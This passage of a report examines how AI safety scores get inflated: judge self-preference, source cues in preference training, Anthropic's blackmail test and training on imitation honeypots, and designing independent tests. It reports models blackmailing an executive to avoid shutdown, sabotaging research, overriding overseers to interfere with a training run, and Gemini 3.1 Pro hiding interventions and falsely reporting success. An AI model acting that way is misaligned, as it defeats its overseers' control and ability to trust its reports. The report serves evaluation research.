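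Family relations have a similar but smaller effect. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open model families compare responses from all four, with no judge grading its own output. A family's responses received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges. They kept the responses fixed and changed the judge, which avoids mistaking better responses for favouritism. When they instead compared how one judge treated different families, Qwen's judge appeared to favour its family by 16 points and Yi's judge did not appear to favour its family at all, largely because Qwen's responses were better. With the responses fixed, both showed a lift of 7.6 points.

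Judges may favour text they find predictable, which would explain both self-preference and preference leakage. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges rate such text higher than people do, whoever wrote it. A model trained on GPT-4o's output presumably writes text that GPT-4o finds predictable. In Awuni and colleagues' data, same-family text was about twice as predictable to the judge, token for token, and accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. However, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less strongly linked to predictability than to response length and the judge's ability to recognise its own output.

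### When the source stands in for the safety label

A response's source can also distort training. If a stronger model wrote the preferred response in every preference pair and the model being trained wrote the rejected one, the model being trained can satisfy the training objective by learning to write like the stronger model, whether or not it learns to refuse harmful requests. Detectors of harmful prompts can similarly rely on cues about a text's source.

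In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of building such pairs. They used DPO to further train six models with seven or eight billion parameters, all of which had already had some safety training, on pairs built from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They then tested the models on 100 requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged here over the six models; lower is safer.

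| Preferred response | Rejected response | GPT-4o's grading | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people, from the original dataset | The model's own | 57 | 86 |
| From a larger open model | The model's own | 55 | 85 |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | 54 | 77 |
| Best of six small models | Worst of six small models | 28 | 63 |
| Best of 11 models | Worst of 11 models | 22 | 36 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14 | 54 |
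| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 26 | 74 |

In the three rows with "best" and "worst", a reward model chose the responses.

The choice of data made little difference to average scores on five general benchmarks, which differed by at most two points between methods, although Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that data from several models improves general performance. Those scores come from separate training runs on UltraFeedback prompts. On TruthfulQA, one of the five benchmarks, all six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when trained on pairs with GPT-4o's responses than on self-generated pairs. A developer who checked only the general benchmarks could therefore have preferred GPT-4o's responses and missed the much worse safety result.

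Wang and colleagues argue that the models learned to recognise the source of a response. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly and the two groups overlapped. Across all the datasets, pairs that were moderately easy to separate produced the safest models. Pairs that were very hard to separate also worked less well, perhaps because they contained little information about safety.

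This shows that the source was easy to learn, but not that the models relied on it. When Wang and colleagues matched the preferred and rejected responses on length, one model's success rate fell only from 51 to 49 per cent. Removing odd formatting raised it to 60, and matching the responses on relevance raised it to 53, so if the model used a cue, it was not length, formatting or relevance.

Much of the difference also has a simpler explanation. When GPT-4o's response was automatically preferred, nobody checked whether it was safer than the model's own. If the model had refused a harmful request, its refusal still counted as the rejected response, and training would have made refusals less likely. It is fairer to compare the rows in which a reward model chose both responses. In those rows, switching from 11 models' responses to the model's own lowered the success rate from 22 to 14 per cent,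 a much smaller drop than from 54 to 14.

Even that smaller effect depends on the grader. Counting refusal phrases reverses it, with 36 per cent for the 11 models and 54 per cent for self-generated pairs. Phrase counting is a poor way to grade, as it was in Wedd's study, but GPT-4o isn't neutral either, since it wrote some of the training responses. If GPT-4o favoured models trained on its responses, the bias was too small to hide their poor results.

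The table has no row for the models before preference training, so it shows which data led to worse safety than other data, but not whether any of the data made the models less safe than they were before.

### Whether the results apply to safety grading

Li and colleagues measured general chat quality, where a judge weighs tone, detail and organisation. A safety judge usually applies a rubric about harm, and the style of a response should hardly matter if it gives working instructions for a bomb. Li and colleagues' results partly support this, because leakage was lowest for maths questions and higher for writing and programming. But leakage was also high when the judges' reasons concerned fairness and responsibility, a category that includes whether a response considers risks.

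Safety grading often involves judgements of that kind. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about emergency referrals than on most others. They also found more on criteria that penalise faults, which make up most of many safety rubrics, than on criteria that reward merits.

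Style also affects safety judges, though the features that matter may differ. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that length has little effect on safety verdicts. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that apologetic phrasing can skew judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. A student that learned from its generator to apologise might therefore score higher with many judges, including those unrelated to the generator.

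Nobody seems to have published a direct test of preference leakage in safety grading. The closest studies measure self-preference or family preference, and their results are mixed:

- Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, tested seven models on child-safety prompts, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. A regression found modest leniency towards a judge's own family, but the failure rates showed no strong pattern of it.
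- Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, graded 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found no material preference for a judge's own family after allowing for how lenient each judge was. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the three judges, came last as a contestant.
- *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that on psychological safety, Gemini scored its own outputs 0.99 points higher than two other judges did, while GPT-5 and Claude each scored their own about 0.12 points lower.
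- *ADVERSA* (2026) compared self-grading with grading by other models in 15 attack conversations, too few to support a conclusion.

Adjusting for each judge's general leniency changes the *aipsy-judge* result. Across all outputs, Gemini's average score was 4.56, GPT-5's was 4.05 and Claude's was 3.67, so Gemini averaged about 0.70 points higher than the other two. Subtracting that difference leaves about 0.3 points of Gemini's apparent self-preference. Claude averaged about 0.64 points lower than the other two overall but only 0.12 lower on its own outputs, which suggests a self-preference of about 0.5 points. These figures are rough because the overall averages include each judge's scores for its own outputs, and there were no human scores for comparison.

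Li and colleagues' design could test safety grading with few changes. Two generators would respond to the same harmful and borderline requests, a researcher would train one student on each set of responses, and both generators would grade both students with a harm rubric. People would need to grade a sample too, since one generator might teach safer behaviour by the other's standard. Until someone runs this test, preference leakage in safety scores is a plausible risk of unknown size, probably smallest for blatant harm and largest for borderline requests.

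### Choosing a judge

Telling a judge to be impartial does not seem to help. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled comparisons and measured how much more often GPT-4 erred in favour of a related model than against it.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge about bias | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
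| One overall correction, estimated from other comparisons | 20.7 |
| A correction estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

The paper's descriptions of this test conflict. The main text says each pair included a response from one of GPT-4's students, but an appendix says the other response came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test partly measured self-preference.

Paraphrasing failed here, although Li and colleagues' more targeted rewriting had halved the leakage in one pair of models. Style control is also risky in safety grading, because a rewriter may omit the detail that made a response dangerous, or refuse to rewrite it. It is better used as a check. If a model's safety score drops after a rewrite that people confirm preserved the content, the model's style was probably raising its score.

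The obvious remedy is to use an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge from the same vendor as the model it is grading. This rule is easy to apply, but vendor is a poor guide to preference leakage. In Li and colleagues' experiments, an older GPT model and an older Gemini model produced little leakage when they judged the students of newer models from the same vendor. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's text produced much more, yet a vendor rule would treat it as unrelated to GPT-4o.

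Evaluators should therefore compare the judge with every generator in the provenance record, including the models that produced those generators' own training data. Often they can't finish the comparison because some entries in the record will be marked "not public". Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree through similar training data or distillation (training on another model's output), and that there is no settled way to measure this. If the judge's weights are public, an evaluator can at least check whether the judge assigns unusually high probability to the tested model's responses compared with other models' responses to the same prompts.

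Using several judges reduces the influence of any one of them. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across families. A panel also fails if most of its members are related to the models being tested. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, two of the three judges were also among the models tested. The benchmark hid the models' names from the judges, but GPT-5.6 Sol was still the only one to rank itself first. It scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29.

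Repeating the grading with different judges is a stronger check. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, re-scored its models with five judges that had no part in training. The main version of the method came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark. Its average lead over the best rival was 7.1 points on one benchmark but only 2.6 and 3.2 on two others, where a modest bias could still matter. For DistressBench, a second panel that shared no judges with the first ranked the 25 models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). However, the scores ranged from 41 to 88 per cent, so a few points of favouritism would hardly change the ranking.

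These checks can't rule out a bias that all the judges share, so humans need to grade some of the responses. Rein and colleagues chose their judges from 455 possible panels, based on each panel's agreement with three clinicians on 75 tasks. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used human labels to weight each judge's vote, and Claude Opus 4.6 received 70 per cent of the weight. Opus was also one of the safest models on their benchmark, so they checked the result by removing it from the panel, and its failure rate was still relatively low.

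A judge can agree well with people overall and still be lenient towards one model, so general agreement does not rule out preference leakage. The human-graded sample should include responses from the related model and at least one unrelated model, so that the evaluator can compare the judge's errors on each. If the judge passes 20 per cent of the related model's harmful responses and 10 per cent of the unrelated model's, detecting that difference reliably takes about 200 harmful responses from each. If a model responds harmfully to one request in 20, people would have to grade about 4,000 of its responses to find that many. Choosing requests on which both models often fail reduces the amount of grading, but the judge's errors on those requests may not be typical.

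## When alignment training imitates the alignment test

Outsiders usually have to guess whether a developer's training data resembled the test behind a safety score, but Anthropic has published this information for one well-known test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained versions of its Claude models on scenarios that imitated the test. The score improved, but the models did not improve correspondingly on a broader assessment. The researchers then got the same score from data that looked nothing like the test.

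### The blackmail test

Anthropic introduced its agentic misalignment test in 2025 to find out whether a model would harm its employer to reach a goal. The model works as an agent, using tools such as email without a person approving each step. In the best-known scenario, it reads a fictional company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Other emails suggest that honest persuasion has failed and that nobody else can step in, so blackmail looks like the only way to avoid the shutdown.

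Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models tried blackmail.

Anthropic's researchers built the scenarios by hand and revised them until two Claude models misbehaved often. They later added scenarios in which a model can sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

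### Training on imitations of the test

Anthropic's first remedy was to train on more honeypots. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues collected Claude's responses, used a judge model to keep about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had not chosen the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of scenario fell from 22 to 15 per cent.

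That gain is small for training on the right response to nearly the same problem, so training data that resembles a test does not guarantee a high score on it. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the transcripts showed the right action but too little of the reasoning behind it. They generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. In the best version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this instruction before training, so the model learned to reason that way without being told to.

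| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots with better-reasoned responses | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers far more kinds of behaviour. An auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of any tool calls. It works from several hundred short descriptions of situations, ranging from requests for help with a murder to chances for the tested model to copy itself to an outside server. A judge model then scores the transcripts.

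Kutasov and colleagues state that training on the imitation honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the held-out auditing measures. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They published the broader scores only as a chart, without the numbers, so readers can't use a difference-in-differences calculation to find how many of the 21 points were provenance inflation.

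### Advice to people with dilemmas

In each conversation in the data that worked better, a user asks for advice about a situation in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences act more often without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the staff can. Claude only helps the user think the problem through. The data contain no honeypots, and Claude takes no actions and has nothing to gain.

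Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the test to about 1 per cent, the same result as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment, ahead of the models trained on either the small or the large honeypot set.

Claude wrote both datasets, so the shared generator can't explain why only the gain from the advice data carried over. The most visible difference between the datasets was how closely they resembled the test.

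The advice data also differed in how its responses were written. Claude checked each finished conversation against the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, and then rewrote the response to fit. Distance from the test achieved little without these improved responses. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehaviour on the test was 19 per cent, barely below the starting rate. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, made almost no difference.

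The honeypot responses had the extra instruction but not this rewriting. To separate the effect of response quality from the effect of resemblance to the test, someone would have to rewrite the honeypot responses in the same way and run the broader assessment again. If the rewritten responses did as well as the advice, response quality would explain the contrast better than resemblance does.

Other results support the idea that training data need not look like the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them designed around blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat-based safety training. The tools were of no use for the tasks, but adding them produced a small but significant improvement on the honeypots.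 They think the model originally failed because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in the unfamiliar setting it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

The advice data were not wholly independent of the test either. To generate them, the researchers started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own interests. They also compared many datasets on the test, and a dataset chosen this way will usually do somewhat better on that test than on a fresh one. The broader assessment is less exposed to this problem, so the advice model's lead there is the more valuable result.

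### Near-zero scores with different histories

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on imitation honeypots. According to Kutasov and colleagues, no other released model had been trained on them as of May 2026. From Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, the company used methods such as training on the advice data.

The Jerusalem Post reported Anthropic's statement that models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing in tests and had perfect scores on agentic misalignment. Haiku 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test and the later models were not, but the published scores do not show this difference.

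The near-zero scores of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 show that these models handle this kind of scenario well. They provide little evidence of how the models behave in other situations, because training that changed little else could produce the same scores. Opus 4.5's score of zero is better evidence of a general improvement, since the model had to apply what it learned from other material. But Anthropic had chosen its training methods partly by their effect on these scenarios, so the test wasn't fully independent of the training.

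Anthropic disclosed the training in its system cards, the long reports it publishes with its models, but not always next to the score.

| Model | Trained on imitation honeypots | Published result | Disclosure in the model's system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts | In sections on test recognition and the model's internals |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Almost perfect; full results withheld | None in the section on the test |
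| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No misbehaviour | Explicit, in the section on test recognition |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* contrasts the result with those of earlier Claude models, which often misbehaved in these settings. The passage mentions that the model tends to suspect a test, but not that it was trained on similar scenarios. Seventeen pages later, in a list of datasets for a different experiment, Anthropic describes synthetic honeypots as coming "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training". Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says it had expanded its safety training to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those tested. A careful reader could connect these statements with the score, but someone who looked up only the score would miss them.

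The large number of prompts does not help much, because all 52,000 were variants of a few core scenarios.

In the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic withheld the full test results because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. The company said it did not trust the test to represent behaviour in real situations and that only a poor result would have been informative. This is a sensible way to treat the score, and it would also have been right for a model trained on similar scenarios, but the section gives test recognition as the only reason.

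Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 states that Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, was never trained on prompts resembling honeypots. This is the clearest statement about Sonnet 4.5 on this point, and it appeared two months after that model's release. The provenance record for a safety score may therefore have to include documents that a developer publishes later about other models.

### A developer's study of its own models

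The case rests mainly on experiments that Anthropic ran on its own models, which outsiders can't repeat because the company has not released the model weights. Most used two smaller lines of Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers' models may respond differently and that they have no systematic evidence about larger models. But a developer has little reason to invent the finding that its own earlier training improved a score without a matching improvement elsewhere.

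The broader assessment is the weakest part of the evidence. The system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 describe Claude models acting as both auditor and judge, and the older version of the assessment that Kutasov and colleagues used probably worked the same way. If so, Claude wrote the training data, conducted the tests and graded the results. A Claude judge might also favour responses that Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, which would be a form of preference leakage.

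*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later card, raises the same problem. It argues that evaluators drawn largely from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The critique concludes that Anthropic states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, but it does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran a version of its audit with models from other companies, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as auditors and averaging the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Opus 4.5 consistently led on the safety measures, and only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came close. Those were the two models that had trained on imitation honeypots, so by this measure they were among the safest available. This fits poorly with Kutasov and colleagues' view that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves "far more frequently"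 than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data, although the audit may include few such situations.

Sonnet 4.5 had also scored more than 50 per cent better than Sonnet 4 on the Claude-judged audit. Imitation honeypots were only one part of Sonnet 4.5's training, so these comparisons between released models can't show what the honeypots contributed. The controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of that, but nobody seems to have repeated their broader assessment with outside judges.

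### Whether the models recognised the test

A model could also score near zero because it realises that the scenario is a test. In the original study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model blackmailed the executive 55.1 per cent of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it concluded that the scenario was a test. A model that always recognised the test, but otherwise behaved like Opus 4, might therefore score about 6.5 per cent without being any safer in real use. This estimate is rough, because a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour.

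Training on imitation honeypots could itself strengthen a model's recognition of tests. In every retained transcript, Claude declined the opportunity to misbehave, so a model could learn to behave well whenever a scenario looks contrived, using that look as a source cue. Anthropic suspected a connection between the broader safety training and Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark on tests. The UK AI Security Institute found such remarks in 16.6 per cent of outputs from an early version of Sonnet 4.5, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. Anthropic also found that the model's internal features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on honeypots during training.

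To see how much recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers took 14 directions in the activations that seemed to represent it and suppressed them one at a time. The table shows the highest resulting rate of misbehaviour.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots, similar to the training data | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
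| 50 research-sabotage prompts from the test | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial-crime prompts from the test | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the scenarios most like the training data, suppressing recognition brought back most of Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour. On the research-sabotage scenarios it brought back little, so recognition probably explains only a small part of the improvement there. The table may exaggerate the effect because it shows the highest of 14 results on small samples. It could also understate the effect, because suppressing one direction may leave other signs of recognition intact. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the misbehaviour that returned.

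The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives another reason to doubt that the model improved mainly because it recognised the tests. Sonnet 4.5 also improved on tests that look just like ordinary use, which it had no way to recognise as tests.

Opus 4.5, trained without the imitation honeypots, remarked on tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 early in training but about as often by the end. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about users' motives led it to consider testing as one of them. If so, data like the advice conversations can also promote test recognition. When Anthropic suppressed recognition in Opus 4.5, misbehaviour rose slightly in the blackmail scenarios and stayed the same in the other two kinds. The company nevertheless stopped treating the test as its main evidence about this risk.

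Later models may recognise tests without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 remarked on tests less than Opus 4.5 but could often distinguish tests from real use. Models may also have been trained on text about the blackmail scenario, since Anthropic published the code in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by using models that had finished pretraining before the test came out.

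When a model recognises a test very often, a low rate of misbehaviour is hard to interpret, whatever the training data were. Sonnet 4.5 remarked on the test in all 50 research-sabotage runs, which left no runs for comparison in which it didn't suspect a test.

### New scenarios in summer 2026

One way to check a near-zero score is to write scenarios that differ from the old ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) does this as a follow-up to the original study, which Lynch also led. In one scenario, the model is a coding agent on a research project at an AI company. The project will remove another model's capacity for introspection, and the agent has objected on that model's behalf. The project's leaders have overruled the agent and scheduled the training run.

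Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the results. The table shows how often five Claude models interfered with the run without permission.

| Model | Unauthorised interventions in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 |

All these Claude models told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the project's data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected a test in 12 of its runs, while no model from another developer did so in more than two. The Claude models therefore rarely voiced suspicion, although they may have recognised the test without saying so.

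Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the old test, overrode its operators in 8 of 20 runs on this one. The two results are compatible because the scenarios differ. In the old ones, models mostly acted to preserve themselves or pursue an assigned goal, whereas here they acted openly to protect another model. A perfect score of zero on the three older kinds of scenario therefore can't support a claim that a model will stay within its authority.

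Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They were searching for failures and had revised this scenario against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in particular, which may make those two look worse than the others. With 20 runs per model, Opus 4.5's true rate could be anywhere from 22 to 61 per cent. The results also can't show whether imitation honeypots had a narrower effect than advice, because neither Sonnet 4.5 nor Haiku 4.5 was among the 12 models. Running the scenario on those two would take little extra work, and including Kutasov and colleagues' experimental versions of Sonnet 4 would make the results more informative.

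### When it makes sense to train on the test

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train on data that resemble a test when the problem is narrow, such as a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak. The developer then wants to fix only that behaviour, so new examples of the same jailbreak test exactly what the developer intends to claim.

They regard blackmail in a contrived office scenario as a symptom of a much broader failure. Nobody expects a deployed model to face that exact scenario, but the test is useful because it may reveal how the model would behave in other situations. Training on imitations of the test can remove the symptom and make the test useless as a warning. For such problems, they recommend training on material unlike the test and using the test to check whether the improvement carries over.

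It is hard to tell in advance whether a failure is narrow. A weakness to one jailbreak may come from a general tendency to trust whatever a user claims, and training on that jailbreak would then hide the tendency. Developers can check by testing the retrained model on related problems that they didn't use for training or for choosing data. Even a test that no training data imitates gradually loses this independence, because each time developers use it to choose between datasets, they fit the model a little more closely to it.

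## Building a test from an independent source

To build an independent safety test, an evaluator has to change the origins that the training data and the old test share, while keeping the test's difficulty and what it measures the same. Writing new prompts is not enough by itself, because they may still come from the old source.

### From a claim to a locked set

The evaluator first writes down the claim that the score should support, because the claim determines what the new test has to keep. If a developer claims that a chat model refuses ordinary people's requests for help with petty crime, the new test needs requests about petty crime in everyday language, but anyone could write them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the scope of its safety benchmark in this way. The benchmark covers single requests in English, in 12 hazard categories, from people who either ask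 outright or try a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. It excludes expert attackers, so a good score supports no claim about them.

Next, the evaluator lists the origins of the training data from the provenance record and decides which of them to change.

| Origin | How to change it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writers | Hire people who contributed nothing to the training data | They may imitate well-known examples |
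| Generator | Use a model that does not appear in the record | It may have learned from the first generator's output |
| Format | Drop the old templates and vary length and layout | A strange format may confuse a model that would otherwise refuse |
| Harm taxonomy | Take the categories from another organisation | The test may measure a different property |
| Judge | Use a judge unrelated to the generators, and have people grade a sample | The new judge may be stricter or more lenient |
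| Date | Use prompts written after the training ended | New prompts may follow old templates |

Changing everything at once gives the best test of a broad claim, but it does not show which change caused a drop in the score. To find the cause, an evaluator can add small side sets that each restore one of the old origins. For example, the main set might contain new requests from human writers, and a side set might put the same requests into the template from the training data. If the model refuses them only in the template, it has probably learned to refuse the template.

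A new test set can be easier or harder than intended, so its difficulty needs its own check. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) describes an example from Codeforces, a competitive programming website whose problems have public and hidden test cases. Programmers usually consider the hidden cases harder, but on problems that appeared after the models' training data ended, the models' programs passed the hidden cases more often than the public ones. The researchers suggest that these hidden cases were easier. Their median input was 27 characters, compared with 38 for the public cases.

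To match difficulty, the evaluator can write about twice as many prompts as the test needs and try them on models that have not trained on the old source. Suitable pilot models include the developer's model before its alignment training and open models whose published data came from elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues included an early OLMo model as a control partly because its training data are public and its developers had done less to optimise it for safety. The evaluator then keeps a set of prompts that the pilot models refuse about as often as those in the old test. If a pilot model had trained on the old source, it would do well on the old test, the evaluator would choose easy new prompts to match, and the comparison would no longer show the inflation.

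Choosing prompts by their results can also bias the estimate of their difficulty. A model that refuses a prompt half the time may happen to refuse it in the pilot, and prompts chosen because the model refused them will look harder on the next run. The evaluator should therefore choose prompts using one set of runs and confirm the match on another. The pilot is also a good time to find ambiguous prompts and measure the judge's errors.

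Finally, the evaluator freezes the prompts, grading instructions, judge and planned comparison before scoring the trained model. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, so that outsiders can later confirm the test stayed the same without seeing the prompts. Developers need a separate test for choosing between training methods.

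### Four ways to get new prompts

Newly collected human prompts are free of any generator's style and can show how people really ask for things, but they are expensive, and harmful requests from real users are hard to obtain. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use prompts recorded without users' knowledge, given the privacy requirements and the nature of the prompts, so they paid companies to write them.

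A different generator costs much less, and the evaluator can give it the same topics as the old one, which makes the two tests easier to match. But the new prompts will have the second model's patterns instead of the first's. A generator with safety training may also tone down the most harmful requests or refuse to write them.

When a third party keeps the prompts private, developers can't train on them, deliberately or by accident, but scores can still be inflated in other ways. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the prompts. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when a company both runs a benchmark and sells services to the developers it grades. They recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The College Board does this with the SAT, an American university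 entrance exam, by keeping current questions secret but publishing specifications and validation studies. For a safety test, the public information should include who or what wrote the prompts, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the prompts share an origin with the training data.

Renewing the test periodically limits how long developers can benefit from a leak or from gradually tuning to the test. However, scores from different versions are not directly comparable, because one version may be harder than the next. Rescoring a few old models on each new version shows how much the difficulty has changed. An evaluator can also combine these options, for example by having a third party collect human prompts, keep them private and replace them every year.

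### RewardBench 2

Some of RewardBench's prompts turned up in Skywork's training data. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, uses mostly new human prompts. About 70 per cent of its prompts came from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 more with some help from AI models. The 450 safety prompts came from CoCoNot, an existing dataset of requests that a model should decline fully or in part. They compared the prompts with 20 widely used tests of chat models, using the Tülu 3 team's decontamination tool, and made sure that none overlapped.

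This check makes RewardBench 2 independent of those 20 tests, which matters because Malik and colleagues wanted to show that its scores predict results on such tests. The check did not cover the data used to train reward models. WildChat is a common source of training data, including for Tülu 3, so a reward model may have trained on other WildChat conversations. The safety prompts are the least independent part because they were already public.

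Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. It would be a mistake to read the whole drop as inflation in the old scores. The first version asks for the better of two responses, so guessing gives 50 per cent, while most of the second asks for the best of four, so guessing gives 25. A model that wins 93.1 per cent of two-way comparisons would put the right response ahead of three wrong ones

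*0.931³ ≈ 0.81*,

or 81 per cent of the time, if the three comparisons were independent. The format alone could therefore cost such a model 12 points. Malik and colleagues also chose deliberately harder material, such as checking whether a response obeys an instruction to avoid the letter "u".

The scores of four Skywork models show where the drop occurred. The table combines their developers' scores on the first version of RewardBench with Malik and colleagues' scores on the second. Skywork trained version 0.2 after removing pairs that overlapped with RewardBench.

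| Model | Overall, first version | Overall, second version | Safety, first version | Safety, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, v0.1 | 92.5 | 73.1 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Smaller, v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Larger, v0.1 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| Larger, v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 93.0 | 96.9 |

The drop was entirely outside safety, where all four models did better on the second version despite its lower guessing rate. The table also shows that removing the overlapping pairs raised both Skywork models' overall scores on the first version but lowered them slightly on the second. This fits the developers' suspicion that the removed pairs had taught preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, although differences of 0.5 and 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. The safety gains, however, carried over to the second version.

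The high safety scores call for some caution because the right response in each safety item declines the request at least in part, while the three wrong ones comply. A reward model that simply prefers refusals would score well, and its score would not show that it also prefers refusals of harmless requests. Malik and colleagues also had to get many of the wrong responses from models with little safety training or by jailbreaking better ones, so which model wrote a response may reveal whether it is right. They found a similar effect in the factuality items, where reward models detected errors more easily when the researchers had told a model to make them than when they arose naturally.

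To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks responses, Malik and colleagues had a chat model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests and let each of 113 reward models pick the best. The scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the average result of the picks. But the seven tests cover areas such as maths, coding, factual knowledge and general chat, so the correlation doesn't show whether the scores predict how well a reward model picks safe responses.

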